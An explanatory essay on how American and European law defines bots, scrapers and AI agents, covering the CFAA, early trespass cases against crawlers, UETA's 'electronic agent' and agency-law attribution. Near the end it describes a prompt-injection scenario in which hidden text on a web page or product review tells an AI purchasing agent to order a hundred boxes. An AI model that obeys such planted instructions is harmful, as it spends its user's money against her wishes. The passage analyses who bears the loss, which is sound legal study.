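# Legal definitions of bots, scrapers and AI agents: what earlier law teaches

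## What a legal definition of software must settle

A bot is software that acts online without a person performing each step. Search engines run crawlers, which visit web pages in bulk by following links. Companies that track prices run scrapers, which extract data from web pages for use elsewhere. Other bots buy concert tickets or post from social media accounts. AI agents, a more recent kind of bot, are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and act through tools, accounts or websites. Since the 1980s, American legislatures and courts have been working out which uses of such software the law should restrict. Lawmakers in the European Union and Britain have addressed the same question, sometimes with laws drafted quite differently. Statutes define "bot" in conflicting ways, and some of the most important ones never use the word.

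When a program visits a website, buys something or posts a message and somebody objects, a lawyer looks in the statute for the words that decide whether the rule applies to that event and who must answer for it. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls these the material scope and the personal scope of a rule, and he leaves personal scope aside as difficult enough to deserve its own paper. Software makes it difficult because several parties can be involved in a single click: the programmer who wrote the code, the company that runs it, the customer who asked for the result, and perhaps another company whose AI model chose the button. Treating what the program did as the act of one of them is a separate legal step, called attribution, which even a careful definition of "bot" can leave unsettled.

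### Catching too much and too little

Suppose a city council wants to stop resellers from booking restaurant tables and selling them on, so it bans the use of software to book a table. The ban covers a diner whose browser fills in her phone number, but not a reseller who pays twenty people to book by hand. It is therefore both over-inclusive, meaning that it covers things its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive, meaning that it misses things its purpose requires it to cover. Both errors depend on the council's purpose, so you can't identify them from the wording alone. The same ban would fit almost perfectly if the council wanted diners to book by phone.

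If the council narrows the ban to software that completes a booking with no person involved, it no longer covers the diner who uses autofill. The ban is still under-inclusive, because the twenty clickers remain legal. The new wording also makes it unclear whether a diner who tells her phone on Monday to take the first free table on Friday is involved in the booking.

That doubt is a failure of precision, one of four further requirements on Schuett's list. The other three are that ordinary people can understand the definition, that they can easily apply it using information they normally have (which he calls practicability), and that it can survive technical change. Imprecision can also make a law unconstitutional in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law violates due process if "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". Courts apply this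 rule most strictly to criminal laws.

Flexibility can conflict with clarity, because a definition that names today's technique is clear but becomes outdated. *Defining Technologies of Our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft technology laws, gives the example of early American telecommunications law. The law's drafters had voice calls over dedicated circuits in mind, and regulators later struggled to classify networks that send data in packets.

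### Four ways to draw the line

Drafters have four main ways to decide which software, or which uses of it, a rule reaches:

- A conduct-based definition names a forbidden act, whatever software someone uses to commit it.
- An automation-based definition applies when a set share of the work happens without a person.
- A capability-based definition applies to software because of what it is able to do, whether or not anyone uses that ability.
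- A relationship-based definition applies to software because of whom it acts for and under what permission.

The council could try any of these. A conduct-based rule would ban the resale of tables and would cover the twenty clickers. The narrowed ban is automation-based because it covers only bookings that no person takes part in. A capability-based rule might cover any program able to make a hundred bookings a minute, even one that a student wrote but never ran. A relationship-based rule might allow a program to book only for a named diner who has told it to.

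Statutes often mix degree of automation with capability. Adams and colleagues trace Congress's first enacted definition of artificial intelligence to a defense authorization act of 2018. One clause of the definition covers systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight, or that can learn from experience". The first test is about the degree of automation, and the second is about a capability.

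The U.S. Senate discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a proposal by Senator Mark Warner, would make large online platforms open their services to software acting for their users. It defines that software almost entirely by its relationship to the user. A "custodial user agent" is a software-based agent that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large platform on the user's behalf, in a way that is transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. The definition doesn't depend on how the software works, so a forty-line script could qualify if its user had properly authorized it.

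The draft specifies whom it binds in a separate definition, that of the "custodial user agent provider", which covers any entity that operates or offers such agents, including a user who runs one for herself. The provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission. Adams and colleagues found a similar structure in many of the AI laws they examined. Companion terms such as "developer", "deployer" and "consequential decision" often determine whom a law covers and when, even though people mostly argue about the definition of AI. Their closing chapter advises drafters to consider leaving AI undefined where the harm in question does not depend on the tool. This is a good case for conduct-based rules as far as it goes, but a drafter who leaves the software undefined still has to define the act.

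### What a website can see

Whether people can apply a definition depends on what they can observe, and a website's operator can observe little. When someone opens a page, a program on her device sends a short message, called a request, to the computer that hosts the site (the server), which sends back a response. *HTTP Semantics*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's technical standard for these messages, includes a four-line sample request that gives the file wanted, the name and version of the program sending the request, the site, and the user's preferred languages. Nothing in it shows whether a person is there. The standard calls a program that starts a request a "user agent", a term that includes web browsers, crawlers, household appliances and light bulbs, and it notes that the term does not imply a human user.

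A program's user-agent string is the line that gives its name and version. Under the standard, a program should normally send one, but whoever controls the program can change the string or switch it off, and the string proves nothing about which program sent it. The IETF discourages developers from borrowing the name of someone else's program because this defeats the purpose of the field. It also tells sites that they can treat a borrowed name as a sign that the user wants pages made for the other program. A site's lawyer might well call the borrowed name a disguise instead. Judge Smith, writing for a federal appeals court in 2026, placed such a string at the core of the dispute in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The AI company Perplexity had chosen not to send a string that would have told Amazon when an AI agent was active and let Amazon block it.

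The standard also has a field that can help identify who is responsible for a robot. Operators should put an email address in it so that a site can contact the person responsible if the robot sends too many requests. But the IETF says sites should not use the address to decide whom to let in, since anyone who observes the request can read it.

Logging in adds a more reliable kind of identification. The web's protocol treats each request as self-contained, so a server cannot generally assume that two requests came from the same program. When a user logs in, she proves who she is once, usually with a password, and the site gives her program a token, often in a small piece of text called a cookie. The program attaches the token to its later requests, and the site treats whatever holds the token as the user. A program she has lent her session to therefore looks much like her to the site. A scraper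 that reads only public pages does not log in, so the site cannot identify it this way.

A site can check whether a person is present with a CAPTCHA, a test such as distorted letters or a grid of photographs that is meant to be easy for people and hard for software. The result is evidence only about the moment of the test. A person can solve it and then hand the session to a script, and a reseller can hire people to solve tests all day. Some AI models can now solve many of them too. So a definition based on automation can depend on whether a person is absent, which the site has no reliable way to establish.

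The last technical distinction is between an AI agent and a fixed script. The author of a script writes every step in advance, such as opening a shop's page, putting "4" in the quantity box and pressing the button. If the shop moves the button, the script fails. An AI agent receives a goal, and nobody writes the steps in advance. It works in a loop, in which a model chooses a step, software carries it out, and the model gets the result before choosing the next one. For example, Smith describes how the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser takes screenshots of what the user's browser shows and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

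Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, hold that this loop, together with access to tools, is what makes software agentic, and that the power of the model matters little. By their definition, a small, old model that runs in a loop and can write to a database is agentic, while a huge model that only produces text is not. They object to legal language about "levels" of autonomy because the loop is either there or it isn't. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) instead treats autonomy as a spectrum, running from agents that need approval for every action to agents that need none. Both descriptions can be right, because systems that have the loop can still differ in how often they stop to ask a person. An automation-based definition has to pick a point on that scale.

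Osmond and Jego also surveyed eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and concluded that the rules are both overbroad and under-inclusive. Their conclusion warrants some caution because they measured the frameworks against a technical definition they had assembled from six AI developers' documentation. A mismatch with engineers' vocabulary is a legal defect only if it makes a rule miss its purpose. The EU's AI Act does not define "agent", and *AI Agents Under EU Law* presents this as deliberate, since the legislature wanted a definition of AI systems that would not need rewriting whenever designs changed.

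In law, an agent is someone who has authority to act for another person and whose acts can bind that person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the engineering definition does not require an agent to be a legal person or hold any legal authority. Calling a program an agent therefore does not settle to whom its acts should be attributed. The same work cites two possible solutions from Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, which are to tie each agent to a legally responsible human or to grant the agent legal personhood and assets from which it could pay a court judgment.

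### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Many American disputes over crawlers, scrapers and AI agents involve the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal statute first passed in 1984. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, retells the popular story that the act began with *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager accidentally gets into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan reportedly saw the film and asked his advisers whether this could happen. The 1984 act was narrow and mostly covered national security secrets, financial records and government computers. Congress amended it heavily in 1986 and widened it again in 1996.

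Berris counts seven kinds of conduct that the CFAA now prohibits, including computer fraud, trafficking in passwords and damaging computers. The prohibition that matters most for bots makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization, or to exceed authorized access, and thereby obtain information from a "protected computer" (18 U.S.C. § 1030). Protected computers include any used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which covers practically every web server. A basic first offense carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if committed for commercial advantage. Victims can also sue. A company usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, but Congress defined "loss" to include the reasonable cost of responding to the offense, so the hours that engineers spend on the response can count.

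This is a conduct-based rule. It does not mention bots, and a person typing by hand can break it as easily as a crawler can. The prohibition opens with "Whoever", and the section's definition of "person" lists individuals, firms, corporations, government bodies and a catch-all "legal or other entity", but not software.

The reach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on two expressions, "access" and "without authorization", that Congress did not define. It defined fourteen other terms in the same section, including "computer", which excludes automated typewriters and hand-held calculators. *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), a critique from the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objects that the law leaves both "without authorization" and "exceeds authorized access" unexplained. The Act does define the second phrase, as accessing a computer with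 authorization and then using that access to get or alter information that one "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". But this definition relies on the two undefined expressions and leaves unclear who is entitled to what, so the complaint is fair in substance.

Whether a bot violates a computer crime statute can depend on what counts as "access" and who can authorize it. If sending a web request is "access", everyone who reads a public page accesses someone else's computer, and doing so is legal only if it is authorized. If "access" means getting past a barrier, a scraper on public pages may fall outside the statute however much it copies. A site owner might withhold authorization through a password gate, a letter telling one company to stop, or the terms of service, the contract a website offers its users, which often forbids "automated means". An account holder might claim the power to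 authorize a program that logs in for her. Courts have disagreed on these questions, and some of their rulings would have made it a crime to break a website's terms.

### The eight programs

Disputes about definitions go better with particular programs in view. These eight differ in who runs them, how much a person does, and whether they log in:

1. A search crawler that follows links across the web and indexes the pages it finds.
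2. A price scraper that copies prices from shops' public pages and does not log in.
3. A ticket-buying script that fills in and submits orders as soon as a sale opens.
4. A screen reader, which reads pages aloud to a blind user, with autofill for her name, address and card number.
5. A scheduled reorder of household goods, which buys the same detergent every month until the customer cancels.
6. A company's scripted chat account, which sends customers replies that an employee wrote in advance.
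7. A browser assistant that acts on a user's request, inside her own browser and on sites where she has logged in.
8. An agent that runs unattended for days on its provider's servers and delegates parts of the job to other agents.

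## Robots and trespass, 1986 to 2003

The web did not exist when Congress amended the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986. Crawlers appeared in the early 1990s, and Fischer (2001), in *When Animals Attack*, a law student's comment on the *eBay* case, recalls that some early ones crashed servers and even whole networks. No statute mentioned crawlers, so site owners who wanted to keep them out had to sue under older law. At first they had most success with a tort (a private wrong for which the victim can sue) that judges had developed for people who meddled with other people's belongings.

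### Trespass to chattels

A chattel is a piece of movable property, such as a horse, a car or a computer. Trespass to chattels covers interference that is too minor to make the wrongdoer pay the chattel's full value. A landowner can sue someone who walks across a field and harms nothing, but the owner of a chattel usually can't sue over a harmless touch. This difference mattered in nearly all the early cases about robots, the judges' usual word for both crawlers and scrapers. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a digest of American case law that judges often follow, a person who uses someone else's chattel without taking it away is liable only if he impairs its condition, quality or value, keeps the owner from using it for a substantial time, or injures the owner or damages something else she owns. Her only legal protection against harmless meddling is the right to use reasonable force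 to stop it.

A web server is a chattel, or movable property, and every request uses a little of its capacity. Trespass to chattels therefore appealed to site owners' lawyers, who did not need to show that a crawler's operator had agreed to a contract or got past a password. Copyright was less useful because it does not protect facts such as prices.

In *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek* (1996), a California appeals court applied trespass to a dialing program that had searched for a phone company's authorization codes and tied up its system, leaving some subscribers unable to get a line. From 1997 federal judges extended the tort to senders of junk email, one of whom had allegedly sent America Online's customers more than 92 million messages in seven months. The courts in these cases didn't have to define a robot, because the owners could point to the burden on their equipment.

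### eBay v. Bidder's Edge

Bidder's Edge, a company with 22 employees, let shoppers search more than a hundred auction sites at once. About 69 percent of the items in its database came from eBay. The two companies tried to agree on a license but disagreed mainly about how Bidder's Edge would search eBay's site, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's opinion in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000). eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to search the site only when a Bidder's Edge user entered a query. Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl all the listings repeatedly and keep its own copy, which made searches faster and let it alert users when an auction changed. In late 1999 eBay blocked 169 internet addresses that it believed the crawler was using. Bidder's Edge routed its requests through other computers (proxy servers), and eBay sued.

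Both sides accepted that the crawler made about 100,000 requests a day. eBay put this at up to 1.53 percent of the requests it received, and Bidder's Edge at no more than 1.11 percent. Judge Whyte did not choose between the figures. On either one the load was small, and eBay could not trace any outage, lost customer or extra expense to it. (eBay blamed Bidder's Edge for part of this gap, because the company had wiped its server logs soon after the suit began. Bidder's Edge blamed hardware failures.)

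eBay's lawyers compared the crawler to an army of 100,000 robots entering a competitor's store each day to check prices. Whyte thought the comparison needed correcting. The robots would have to make up fewer than two in every hundred customers, get in nobody's way and be invisible, and robots like that might threaten no irreparable harm at all.

Whyte granted a preliminary injunction anyway, reasoning that other auction sites would copy Bidder's Edge if he refused. One of eBay's experts asked what would happen to its servers if 30 or 40 companies adopted the same business model. At 1.53 percent each, 40 crawlers would add roughly 60 percent to eBay's load. Whyte had little doubt that many imitators would substantially impair the system, and he held that California law did not require eBay to wait for that to happen before seeking relief.

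The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes forty companies. Whyte's support for that assumption was the experts' predictions and the fact that other aggregators were already listing eBay's auctions, some under license. According to eBay's own figures, the crawler's share of requests had already fallen to 0.74 percent by February 2000.

The reasoning also has no obvious limit, because almost any use of a server looks harmful if a judge assumes that enough others will do the same. Whyte noted that Google, Yahoo! and others respected robots.txt, a file in which a site tells crawlers which pages to leave alone, but this did not lighten the load from their crawlers. A search engine that kept crawling after a site objected would have been in the same legal position as Bidder's Edge. One passage went further and, read alone, makes harm unnecessary. Even if the crawler used only a little of eBay's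 capacity, Whyte wrote, it deprived eBay of that portion, and "The law recognizes no such right to use another's personal property."

Whyte defined a software robot as a program that searches other people's websites and copies or retrieves what it finds. A web browser nearly fits this description, but his reasoning did not depend on the definition. He gave more weight to repetition, holding that the crawler exceeded any permission eBay gave the public once it began making repeated queries.

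His order, however, barred Bidder's Edge from using "any automated query program, robot, web crawler or other similar device" to copy any part of the auction database without written permission. Although the ruling was about the load on eBay's servers, the ban covered even a single automated query a month. Bidder's Edge could still collect the same listings by other means, such as having many people copy them by hand.

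### Register.com's customer list

Register.com sold domain names, the addresses of websites. Its contract with ICANN, the nonprofit body that administers the domain name system, required it to let anyone look up the contact details of a name's owner. Verio, which sold website hosting, wanted to reach new owners before its competitors did. Each day it downloaded a list of all names ending in .com, .net and .org and compared it with the previous day's list to find the new ones. Its scraper then queried the databases of Register.com and other sellers for the new owners' details, and Verio's sales staff contacted the owners.

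In the first ruling in *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio Inc.* (2000), Judge Jones of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found a likely trespass on weaker evidence of load than eBay had offered. A Register.com executive estimated that the scraper took up 2.3 percent of the system's resources, then admitted that he had measured neither the system's capacity nor the scraper's share of it. Jones agreed that this undercut the estimate, but she found that "mere possessory interference" was enough and quoted Whyte's passage about using another's property.

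In Register.com v. Verio, Judge Jones had better evidence that other companies would copy the defendant than Judge Whyte had in eBay v. Bidder's Edge. Verio had testified that it saw no need to limit how many other companies harvested the data, and its internal documents acknowledged that such queries could overload the databases.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, affirmed Judge Jones's injunction in *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc.* (2004). Judge Leval relied on the forecast that it was "highly probable" others would imitate Verio and crash the system. He also wrote that Jones had found that the scraper used a significant portion of Register.com's capacity, which is hard to reconcile with her own account of the evidence. A third judge, Fred Parker, wanted to overturn most of the injunction but died before the decision. His colleagues published his draft opinion,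 which still upheld the trespass claim.

In *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com*, another scraping case, a federal court in Los Angeles reached the opposite result from *eBay*. In March 2000 the judge doubted that entering a public website could be trespass at all, "since all are invited to enter". In August he refused an injunction because the scraper used Ticketmaster's computers very little and he saw no "specter of dozens or more parasites joining the fray".

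All three disputes depended mainly on a forecast of how many others would imitate the defendant. To make that forecast, a judge has to decide who counts as doing the same thing. Whyte considered auction aggregators, and Jones considered internet service companies. A judge who counted every program that reads a page on a shopper's behalf would predict far more imitators. The forecast therefore needed something very like a definition of a robot, even though trespass law seemed to do without one.

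### Intel v. Hamidi

The leading decision on harm, *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), involved mass emails rather than a web robot. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails criticizing the company's employment practices over 21 months, to as many as 35,000 addresses at a time. He broke through no security and removed anyone who asked from his list, though he switched computers to get around Intel's attempts to block him. Nothing suggested that the messages had slowed Intel's system. Two lower courts barred him from sending more, but the Supreme Court of California reversed them by four votes to three.

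Justice Werdegar, for the majority, held that an electronic message is a trespass to a computer only if it damages the machine or impairs its working, or threatens to do either. The time employees spent reading and discussing the emails did not count as injury, because employees' time is not a chattel. Intel's work on blocking the messages did not count either, because otherwise an owner could turn any unwanted contact into an injury by trying to prevent it.

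Werdegar also wrote that Whyte's passage about using another's property, standing alone, misstated California law. Because a state's highest court has the last word on that state's law, the passage was no longer good law there. The ruling did not govern New York law, and the Second Circuit affirmed Jones's injunction seven months later. Werdegar did not reject the result in *eBay*, however. She read the case as resting on the threat that others would imitate the crawler and cause harm, and observed that Intel had shown no likelihood that others would copy Hamidi. A California site owner could still win against a crawler that used little server capacity by persuading a judge that many others would follow.

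### The case for and against a harm rule

A harm rule helps a court faced with unfamiliar software because the judge can ask what happened to the server without deciding what a robot is. The rule usually imposes liability for programs that tie up the lines, but not for search crawlers or lone price scrapers. It also applies equally to people and software, so someone who jams a system by hand is as liable as someone who does it with a script.

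Site owners replied that requiring proof of harm left them with no remedy against unwelcome visitors who put little load on their systems. Their technical defenses were weak. Bidder's Edge used proxies to evade 169 blocks, and blocking the proxies too would have shut out innocent users who shared them. The evidence of harm that owners needed might also be in the defendant's logs. Justice Brown, dissenting in *Hamidi*, objected that Intel had spent millions of dollars on its system to make its employees more productive, and that Hamidi was free to use his own website or the mail.

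Richard Epstein, a law professor writing for industry groups, asked the California court to give servers the same protection as land. He expected most owners to keep admitting visitors because openness benefits them, and thought "simple one-on-one negotiations" would produce a license where an owner refused. Mark Lemley, writing for a group of law professors, answered that internet users would then need advance permission from the owner of every server their messages passed through. Lawrence Lessig had made a related point about eBay, which profits from an open network whose costs would rise if machines had to negotiate before entering each site.

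The *eBay* record gives some support to both sides. eBay did license other aggregators, as Epstein's theory predicts. But its talks with Bidder's Edge failed twice, and Whyte suspected that eBay wanted the injunction partly to improve its bargaining position on the license. One auction site can negotiate with a few aggregators, but it is hard to see how a search engine could negotiate with every site on the web. The California majority described the debate but declined to settle it, leaving any new rule to the legislature.

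In *Cybertrespass*, Epstein (2003) also defends strong exclusion rules because they protect privacy. Courts had gradually extended the boundaries of property to stop electronic eavesdropping, and he thinks everyone is better off for it. The argument is persuasive for wiretaps, but much less so for auction listings that eBay showed to anyone who searched for them.

Fischer suspects a different motive, that eBay turned to trespass law to hold back personal agents, programs that look things up for an individual user. This is a shrewd guess about where the technology was going, but it doesn't fit the facts well. eBay was willing to accept searches that a user had asked for, but refused to allow bulk copying.

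### The student-tour scraper

Meanwhile, another line of cases tested whether a site owner could stop a scraper without showing that it strained the server. In 2000, several former employees of EF, a student travel company, founded a rival, Explorica, and set out to undercut EF's prices. Explorica's vice president, Philip Gormley, considered typing in the prices from EF's brochures, but instead hired a consultancy, Zefer, which wrote a scraper in three days.

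The address of each price page on EF's site contained one code for the departure city and another for the tour, such as BOS for Boston and PTG for Paris and Geneva. The scraper took a pair of codes from a spreadsheet, built the address, requested the page, saved the prices it found and moved on to the next pair. In two runs it sent more than 30,000 requests and collected 60,000 lines of data. EF found out about a year and a half later, through an unrelated lawsuit.

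EF had never noticed the scraper, so it would have struggled to prove that the scraper harmed its system. It won an injunction under the CFAA, where liability depends on authorization. The trial judge held that the scraper was unauthorized because it went beyond the "reasonable expectations" of EF and its ordinary users.

In *EF Cultural Travel BV v. Explorica, Inc.* (2001), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, upheld the order on a narrower ground. Gormley had signed a confidentiality agreement with EF and then passed inside knowledge, including the codes, to Zefer, so Explorica had probably exceeded its authorized access. The judges left open whether using a scraper was enough by itself. They also held that the $20,944.92 EF had paid to check whether its website was compromised counted as a "loss" under the Act, even though the scraper had damaged nothing.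 Under California trespass law, by contrast, Intel's efforts to block Hamidi did not count as harm.

Zefer had signed no confidentiality agreement, so in its separate appeal, *EF Cultural Travel BV v. Zefer Corporation* (2003), the First Circuit had to consider the scraper itself. Chief Judge Boudin called it just "a computer program that accesses information contained in a succession of webpages". He said anyone could work out the codes by looking at EF's web addresses. He rejected the "reasonable expectations" test as too imprecise, remarking that EF would have been just as unhappy if Explorica had copied the prices by hand. He wrote that a public site could easily state what it prohibited: "If EF wants to ban scrapers, let it say so". The injunction remained in force, but it only stopped Zefer from helping Explorica.

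Bellia (2004) distinguishes rules that let a site exclude visitors by giving notice, rules that depend on technical barriers, and treating sites as a commons. Boudin's rule relies mainly on notice, though he accepted that a password also limits authorization. A notice rule covers unwanted scrapers that put too little load on a site to harm it, which a harm rule misses. But it leaves the site's lawyers to define what is forbidden, and their early attempts were poor.

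Register.com's terms barred anyone from using its data to "enable high volume, automated, electronic processes" that applied to its systems. Judge Jones held that this did not cover Verio's scraper, because the clause restricted what people did with the data after collecting it, and Verio used automation to collect the data. But she accepted the lawsuit itself as notice to Verio that its scraper was unwelcome.

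Courts also had to decide whether notice of a site's terms could bind someone who never clicked "I agree". Verio argued that it wasn't bound by Register.com's marketing restrictions because they appeared only after each query had returned its data. Judge Leval compared Verio to a man who bites into an apple at a roadside stand and sees the price only as he leaves. He may owe nothing for the first apple, but he can't come back every day and claim not to know the price. Verio's daily queries, which a person might never have made by hand, helped prove that it knew the terms.

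eBay's user agreement erred in the other direction. Without written permission, nobody could monitor or copy eBay's pages by robot, by any other automatic device or even by a "manual process", which on its face covers a bidder who writes down the price of a Beanie Baby. Boudin left open whether public policy might limit what a site can forbid in this way.

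## Electronic agents in contract law, 1999 to 2026

Register.com could hold Verio to its terms partly because people at Verio knew about them. Many business orders in the 1990s involved no such person. A carmaker's computer would detect that a part was running low and send an order to a supplier's computer, which checked the order against preset limits, accepted it and released the shipment. A contract normally needs one party to accept the other's offer, but nobody on either side had read the offer or known of the acceptance. A company that regretted the deal might argue that it had never agreed to it.

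American legislatures treated such software as a tool through which its user agreed, not as a person capable of agreeing or as an agent in the legal sense. In July 1999 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body that drafts statutes for states to enact, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA). Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. Congress passed a similar federal law, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000.

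### The definition, phrase by phrase

UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or similar automated tool "used independently" to start an action or respond to electronic records or another party's performance, "in whole or in part" and "without review or action by an individual".

"Used independently" describes how somebody uses a program. A spreadsheet macro that sends out orders is an electronic agent when it runs unattended, but not when a clerk checks each order first. "Independently" does not imply that the program has a will. The official comments call an electronic agent a tool with "no independent volition of its own", and Judge Smith's 2026 opinion in *Amazon v. Perplexity* also treats an AI assistant as a tool.

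"In whole or in part" most naturally means that software can do just some of the job, such as taking an order for a book that a clerk then packs. The Act doesn't specify how large the part must be.

Under UETA, an electronic agent acts "without review or action by an individual", but the definition does not say when that review or action must be absent. People are always involved at some point, whether in writing the program, starting it or later reading the bill. The E-SIGN definition in the U.S. Code is nearly identical but adds "at the time of the action or response". Those words would resolve the doubt about whether a phone is an electronic agent when a diner tells it on Monday to book the first free table on Friday. Her instruction is not review or action at the time of the booking, so the phone is an electronic agent.

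The 1999 definition also fits AI agents, because it covers software that pursues a goal unattended. The drafters mainly had preset programs in mind, but in their comments they quoted a 1996 article about computers that might "learn through experience", and accepted that electronic agents might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically". They wrote that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly, though courts will have little need to.

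### What the definition does

Under UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of" what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, as when someone buys from an online shop. According to UETA's comments, the intention that contract law requires comes from programming and using the machine. Other law determines the contract's terms. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes a similar Australian rule, under which a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed each action of an automated message system.

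A separate rule attributes an electronic record or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person", and under the comments, the acts of her employees and electronic agents count as hers. One example in the comments is a computer that issues a purchase order in its owner's name when stock runs low. The drafters admitted that this might seem obvious, but they wanted to make sure that nobody attributed the order to the machine.

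The E-SIGN Act protects a contract made through electronic agents only if their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but it does not define when an action is attributable. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads this as letting courts decide when attribution is appropriate.

Neither statute licenses or forbids any software. They don't limit how fast a program may buy, require its user to register it or disclose it to the seller, or oblige a shop to deal with software. UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to do business electronically, and they can agree to that without agreeing to deal with bots. A ticket-buying script could therefore form a valid contract for every seat it buys and still break the seller's terms.

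### A hundred boxes instead of ten

Suppose a café owner wants ten boxes of paper cups at $40 a box but ends up with an order for a hundred, raising the price from $400 to $4,000. Whether she can cancel under UETA depends on how the mistake happened.

If she typed the extra zero herself on the supplier's website, she may have a right to cancel. The Act gives this right to an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. She has no such right if the website shows her a confirmation screen with the quantity on it, and the drafters hoped the rule would encourage sellers to add one. To cancel, she must promptly tell the supplier about the error and that she did not intend to be bound, take reasonable steps to return the cups, and not have used or benefited from any of them. The supplier's terms can't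 remove this right.

Suppose she told an AI agent to buy ten boxes and it ordered a hundred. The order counts as hers, like the automatic purchase order in the comments. She can't use the right to cancel, because the drafters limited it to human error and classed an electronic agent's mistake as a "system error". A confirmation screen would not have helped either, since her agent would probably have clicked through it.

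She might be able to cancel the order if she and the supplier had agreed on a security procedure, such as a confirmation code for any order above fifty boxes. She must have followed the procedure, and the supplier must have skipped it when it would have caught the order. However, this rule covers errors in transmission between the parties, and the supplier could reply that the message arrived exactly as her agent had sent it.

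Otherwise, under the Act, the ordinary law of mistake applies. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a party who alone was mistaken can escape the contract only if she did not bear the risk of the mistake. She must usually also show that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. If she has bought ten boxes a month for three years, a sudden order for a hundred may well have given the supplier reason to know. If she is a new customer, it looks like a normal order from a bigger café. The supplier could also argue that she accepted the risk by delegating the purchase to software she knew might misread her.

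### Why so broad a definition caused little trouble

UETA's definition of an electronic agent is too broad to use in a prohibition. It covers the software that an online shop uses to take orders, so a law that borrowed it to ban electronic agents from ticket sales would ban the ticket seller's own website. In UETA, though, the definition mainly serves to defeat the objection that no person reviewed the deal. A program that it covers needlessly gains no undue privilege, and a deal that falls outside it usually binds the parties anyway, because a person took part. Being over-inclusive or under-inclusive therefore does little harm, whereas the injunction against Bidder's Edge did harm in proportion to its breadth, because it prohibited everything it covered.

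Commercial habits also helped. Companies that traded by computer often agreed in advance how to handle errors, and a shopper who received the wrong goods could return them or dispute the charge with her card company. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws, reports in the guide to its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* that people still used automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk transactions and for dealings under agreed frameworks such as online platforms.

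AI agents disturb this arrangement because they can make a bad deal even when nobody gave them a faulty instruction. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Under UETA, the below-cost sales would count as sales by whoever ran the shop. Hard bargaining by a customer does not invalidate a contract, so the law of mistake would help the shop only where a price was so absurd that the customer must have known something was wrong.

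Manipulation through a web page is a harder case. A page can contain an instruction, invisible to people, for any AI agent reading it to order a hundred boxes. If the supplier planted the instruction, the café owner can claim fraud, or at least that the supplier caused her mistake. If a stranger hid it in a product review, she and the supplier are both innocent, but one of them must bear the loss.

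UETA allows her to argue that the order wasn't her act. The comments discuss a related dispute, in which somebody claims that a hacker sent the order, and suggest that a security procedure could show that the message came from that person's business. Here such a procedure would work against her, because the stranger never pretended to be her and her own agent sent the order from her own account. The drafters did not have in mind a tool that can take instructions from a third party.

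### Does agency law fill the gap?

Human agents also misunderstand instructions and fall for tricks, and agency law has rules about who bears the loss. An agent's contract binds the principal, the person the agent acts for, if she authorized it (actual authority). It also binds her if her own words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that she had authorized it (apparent authority). A café owner who sends an assistant to buy ten boxes has not authorized a hundred, but she may have to pay for a hundred if she let the supplier believe that the assistant could choose the quantity.

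An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, proposes giving sufficiently sophisticated programs the status of legal agents, arguing that people who use or deal with such programs otherwise lack adequate protection. Baker McKenzie applies the same concepts to AI agents in practice by examining the permissions, credentials and instructions a company gave its agent and how the company presented the agent's authority to others.

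The main objection to treating software as a legal agent concerns consent. Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that agency is a fiduciary relationship that arises by agreement and requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit. Software, unlike a human agent, does not agree to work under the principal's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* likewise holds that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) criticizes scholars for applying a "duck test", which treats software as a legal agent if it looks and acts like one.

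The objection is right about the relationship, but courts could still borrow the rules on authority. Apparent authority depends on what the principal conveyed to the other side, so a judge can apply the test without deciding whether the software consented. UETA leaves room for this because the effect of an attributed record depends on "the context and surrounding circumstances". Borrowing the rules would make little difference in the café example, because agency law and the law of mistake would both lead the judge to consider what the supplier could have known. The supplier received an order from the owner's own account, to which she had given the agent access, and could reasonably believe that she wanted a hundred boxes.

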